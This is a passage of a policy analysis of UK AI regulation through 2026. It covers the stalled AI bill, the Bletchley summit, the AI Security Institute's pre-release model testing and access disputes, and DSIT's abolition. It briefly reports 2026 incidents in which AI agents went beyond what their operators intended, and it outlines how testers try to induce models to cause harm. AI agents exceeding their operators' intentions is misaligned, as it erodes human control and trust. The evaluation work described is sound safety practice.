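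The EU's act has lasted better. It came into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, which were due to start in August 2026.

### Labour's promised law

Labour won the July 2024 election. In the King's Speech that month, the new government said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but it did not name a bill. It replied to the committee in January 2025.

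The government agreed that Britain needed a law specifically on AI, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It planned binding requirements for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems", as quoted by Wiggin. This went further than the committee, which had asked the government only to be ready to legislate.

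Ministers promised to consult soon, and Burges Salmon pointed to another government paper that suggested spring 2025. Ministers also offered to help regulators with guidance for each sector, partly through a new Regulatory Innovation Office, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

The consultation did not appear that spring, and it is unclear whether the government finished or published the gap analysis. Parliament has done some of that work itself. In November 2026, the business and science committee listed ten gaps of the kind a gap analysis should have found.

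By then ministers were under pressure from several sides. In September 2026 Parliament's human rights committee called for a comprehensive AI law, with obligations matched to each system's risks. The same month, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, now prime minister, to back the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government rejected the idea (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Britain had also not signed a Finnish-led declaration that AI should stay under human control, according to *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

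The government has meanwhile sought some powers over AI companies through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In October it proposed a new clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If Parliament passes the clause, ministers will have some of the powers that an AI bill might have given them. But the bill is mainly meant to protect essential services from attack, and Burnham has acknowledged that it does not deal fully with the wider problems of AI.

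Burnham told the Liaison Committee on 30 November that more AI-assisted cyber-attacks had been reported to the national cyber security agency that month than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He also warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the four safeguards that Burnham wants other countries to accept: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. Britain will pursue them through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact".

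Asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. The government has no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government's reply to the human rights committee, which Business Quarter dated to 20 November, emphasised existing regulators, much as the white paper had. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, campaigners accused the government of a "continued failure" to regulate AI in line with human rights. They also complained that the reply had not appeared, perhaps because they wrote the letter before it came out.

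Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, has since gone further than Burnham. He told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, Constantin (2026) reported on 7 December in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. Sunak had objected that nobody knew what to put in a law, but Reynolds's objection would apply even to a well-designed one. The EU's experience is some evidence against his objection, because the main American developers kept selling their models there after the rules for general-purpose models took effect. However, Britain is a much smaller market, so a company would lose less by leaving it.

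In 2023 the committee thought a law unlikely before late 2025. This was right and, if anything, too optimistic, because the government had still not introduced a bill by December 2026. The election explains only the first part of that delay. Labour had a large majority from July 2024 and agreed six months later that a law was necessary, so it chose the rest of the delay. If Burnham waits for the G20 summit in November 2027, a bill will come at least four years after the King's Speech that the committee had hoped to influence.

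The forecast about Europe was only partly right. Most of the big American developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, although Meta refused, so European rules do have influence beyond Europe. But they have not become a settled world standard, and British ministers are holding back for a different reason, which is Reynolds's worry about losing access to foreign companies' models. The committee did not account for that dependence in its argument. A short bill in 2023 would not have removed it, but could have given regulators a legal duty to consider the five principles, a duty they still do not have.

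## The AI Safety Institute, the Bletchley Park summit and who oversees the institute now

While ministers put off a law, they tried to make advanced AI safer by holding an international summit and setting up a government team to test new models. The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. In its report that August, the committee had asked the government to base the discussions on the twelve challenges and to invite as many countries as possible. It also wanted a separate forum where democracies could protect each other against hostile uses of AI.

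### What happened at Bletchley Park

On 8 November the committee questioned Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had been Rishi Sunak's representative for the summit, and Emran Mian, the DSIT official in charge of digital technologies.

The summit's agenda was narrower than the committee's list of twelve challenges, because most of the government's objectives concerned "frontier" AI, the most advanced models. It still covered some of the challenges. Clifford told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that there were sessions on misuse and on harm to society, including bias. In one demonstration, a model gave less ambitious advice when the person asking seemed to be working class. Copyright got less attention. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), the Labour MP Kevin Brennan complained the next day that the government had excluded the creative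 industries. Michelle Donelan replied that a two-day meeting about frontier AI could not include everybody.

All twenty-eight countries that took part signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. It was the first shared statement on the risks of frontier AI that both the United States and China signed, though Clifford confirmed that it created no formal obligations. The countries also agreed to nominate experts for a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The number of countries was well short of "as many as possible", and Clifford admitted that the place of poorer countries was still an open question.

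A session on the second day for the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and South Korea was the nearest thing to a forum for democracies. It produced an agreement on testing AI models, which China did not join. When Aaron Bell asked whether China had objected to the agreement, Clifford said there had been no disagreement. He said the government had always meant to hold that session without China, whose minister was at a parallel meeting of all 28 countries. He described Chinese and western AI companies as "in two separate universes", because the Chinese companies had no customers abroad and the western ones had none in China.

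The Bletchley testing agreement was a poor basis for a lasting policy because it does not cover Chinese models with published weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that Chinese developers were increasingly publishing their models' weights. Such models are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release, and the MPs thought they could spread widely through the British economy.

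Bell also asked whether the follow-up summits in South Korea and France would be about safety. Clifford said both hosts had accepted on that basis. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to assess and manage severe risks from their models. France, however, called its 2025 meeting an "AI Action Summit" and gave safety less prominence. Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

### The agreement on testing

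Nine developers accepted the testing agreement: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. They said they would work with governments to test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before releasing them.

Clifford used GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, to explain the need for this. OpenAI finished it in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it, mostly in-house. Clifford thought this responsible but did not expect companies to keep doing it. OpenAI had no serious rival at the time, but a company would now lose sales with every month of testing. Private companies also know too little about the worst biological and cyber threats to test for them properly.

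Dawn Butler asked how firm the developers' promise was. Clifford replied that it was not a law and that the developers could, in theory, "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", although they had made it in good faith. A day later Donelan told the Commons that the agreement was "truly a game changer".

Matt Rodda, speaking for Labour, asked what would happen if a company stopped cooperating, or if a new one never joined. Donelan did not answer directly, but said that a law would take about a year and that the next models were due within six months. The timing was a good reason to make a voluntary agreement first, but it did not explain why the government could not prepare a law at the same time.

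### From taskforce to institute

The government's AI testing body began work in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million and the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair, and was soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Just before the summit, Sunak announced that it would become a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, and the government promised to maintain its 2024–25 level of annual funding until the end of the decade. The institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), described it as the first state-backed organisation devoted to the safety of advanced AI in the public interest.

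Mian told the committee that the government did not want companies "marking their own homework", a phrase borrowed from Sunak. Greg Clark was more worried about AI already in use. The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, had just said that a new US institute would issue technical guidance to regulators, and Clark asked whether the British one would do the same. Mian said it was too early to answer definitively, and Clark concluded that "we are already behind".

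In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not focus on freedom of speech. This moved the institute further from the concerns of Clark, who had got Clifford to agree at the 2023 hearing that bias was a safety risk.

Before voluntary testing starts, the developer and the institute negotiate an access agreement. Clifford described this agreement as very complex because it has to protect commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. The institute chooses which models to test by estimating how dangerous they might be, based partly on the computing power used to train them and on how many people will be able to use them.

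The testers then try to get the model to do harm, for example by helping to plan a biological attack. In principle they need at least the access the public will have. If the developer plans to offer only a chatbot, a chatbot is enough. If customers will be able to retrain the model on their own data, the testers need to try that too, and if the developer will publish the weights, the testers need the whole model. Stephen Metcalfe asked whether a model might learn from the tests. Clifford said the institute's agreements prevented developers from using its questions in later versions.

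The institute does not certify models as safe and has no say over their release. A developer can therefore refuse it access, or grant access and ignore the findings. Tests of models intended for public release also miss any model that a company keeps for its own use. In 2026 the business and science committee listed weak controls on such internal use among the ten gaps it identified.

### The committee's verdict in 2024

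In its final report, the committee praised the institute for quickly building an "impressive and growing team", with recruits from Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, and wanted the next government to let it keep hiring such people. The committee also credited the institute with a "decisive role" in shaping Britain's approach to regulation, but noted that it was not itself a regulator.

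The committee's summary called the institute's reported difficulty in getting access to unreleased models, "if accurate, a major concern". The caveat was justified, because the committee's evidence was thin. It came from an April 2024 article in *Politico*, which reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed testing before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. Donelan had also declined to tell the Commons which models the institute would test. In May 2024 the institute published results for five models, but all five were already available to the public. The committee cited no evidence from the developers about the institute's access.

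The committee asked the government to publish a list of the models the institute had tested before release, with a summary of the findings. It also asked whether developers had changed their models as a result or had refused to. If any developer had denied access altogether, the committee wanted the government to name the developer and report its reasons.

The request was sensible because publicity was the only penalty available under a voluntary agreement. The tests mattered particularly to the committee because its answer to the black box challenge relied on testing what models do. But naming companies could have made them less willing to cooperate, and the government needed their goodwill. The developers may also have been cautious in good faith, since sharing an unreleased model risks a leak and a delay, and a company's competitors may be taking neither risk.

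The government's reply of January 2025 promised a law to put the institute on a statutory footing. According to Wiggin, the law was meant to strengthen the institute's role in leading "voluntary collaboration with AI developers", and the government was still working to secure agreements giving it access to models for testing before and after release. If Parliament had passed the law, it might have made the institute permanent without giving it any right of access to companies' models.

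### What access the institute has now

Access had improved by the time of the reply. The British and American institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results in November and December 2024 respectively. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the British institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

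Ministers now rely on this work. On 7 September 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave the Commons a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), on the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. One of the incidents happened at the institute. Narayan cited the institute's finding that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

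Reports in the same month showed how easily the institute could lose its access to new models. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not offered it the new Claude Mythos 5.1, which Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, called a "humbling moment" for the institute. On 24 September *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, pointed out that Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

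The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before developers shared models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026) quotes a blunter explanation in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*: "because they're American companies". The first reason has some merit, since a model that is good at finding security flaws is also dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them.

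The Trump administration then changed its mind, ending a 17-day interruption. The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that developers could again give Britain early access, and The Straits Times picked up the story in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The committee did not foresee this problem in 2024. It treated access as a matter between the British government and the developers, and proposed to embarrass any company that refused. That would achieve little if a company was refusing at its own government's request. A British law requiring access would be stronger, but an American developer could then face contradictory demands from two governments and might keep its model out of Britain.

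The institute still doesn't have the statutory footing that ministers promised in 2025, or any legal power to make a company hand over a model. The proposed clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could change this if Parliament passes it. For now, the institute relies on voluntary cooperation, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said "does not guarantee access to new models before release".

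### The closure of DSIT

In July 2026, after Andy Burnham became prime minister, the government announced that it was abolishing DSIT, the institute's parent department, and dividing up its work. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, took over the institute, AI strategy and the use of AI in public services. Science and innovation went to the expanded business department, while online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. A new AI Taskforce, unrelated to the 2023 one, would sit close to the prime minister and direct overall strategy.

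The government argued on 22 July, in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and belong where they can have the most direct effect. This is fairly persuasive for AI, because almost every department has to deal with it and the centre of government is better placed than a junior department to make the others act. One drawback is that the department responsible for testing AI must now also get the civil service to use more of it, though DSIT had much the same conflict.

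Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, objected that the departments taking on DSIT's responsibilities "may lack capacity to give them the attention they need" (Civil Service World, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, 2026). The committee also pressed ministers to confirm their plans for science as soon as possible (Times Higher Education, *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*, 2026). The July announcement had assigned each policy area to a department but did not cover individual teams or their budgets. On 6 August Onwurah was still complaining that ministers had not confirmed press reports of where DSIT's teams would go (Civil Service World, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, 2026). Peers had raised similar concerns about funding and strategy in July (Saran, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*,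 2026).

In the reorganisation, Burnham also abolished the cabinet committee on digital and technology policy, where ministers could settle disagreements about technology. Research Agenda noted that no remaining cabinet committee had a specific brief for science or technology.

In her 4 September letter to Narayan about the Hugging Face attack, Onwurah also raised concerns about Clifford, who had presented the testing agreement to the committee in 2023. He had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic, one of the companies that signed the agreement, and intended to stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the letter, which the House of Commons published, and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic.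 On 8 September Research Agenda ran a story headlined "MPs push for scrutiny on AI Security Institute and ARIA".

The same day, the ministers in charge of the Cabinet Office, the business department and the culture department wrote jointly to the committee about DSIT's closure. The joint letter illustrates the difficulty for the committee, which now has three secretaries of state to question instead of one.

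On 15 September the committee held a hearing on the closure. Its witnesses were Simon Kaye of the think tank Re:State, Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government, Alicia Greated of the Campaign for Science and Engineering, Paul Nurse of the Royal Society, Laura Gilbert of the Tony Blair Institute and Dom Hallas of the Startup Coalition. The committee planned to ask them about the effects of splitting DSIT's work, including those on AI policy and the new taskforce. It called no ministers and nobody from the AI institute that day.

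### Which committee examines the institute

In practice, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne (Labour), has taken over oversight of the institute. On 13 October it opened a long-term inquiry into AI by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on topics including their work with the institute, and finally questioned the institute itself and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

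It is less clear which committee formally oversees the institute. Byrne's committee examines the business department, but the institute belongs to the Cabinet Office, which has traditionally answered to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee. Narayan is a minister in both departments, so Byrne's members have good reason to question him about AI. Onwurah's committee now has a smaller remit but can still investigate AI, as it did in 2016.

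Several committees can therefore ask the institute about a dangerous model or a dispute with Washington. Routine scrutiny of its budget, staffing and management is more likely to be neglected. When DSIT existed, one committee did this as part of its ordinary work, but an inquiry into AI safety may never cover it.
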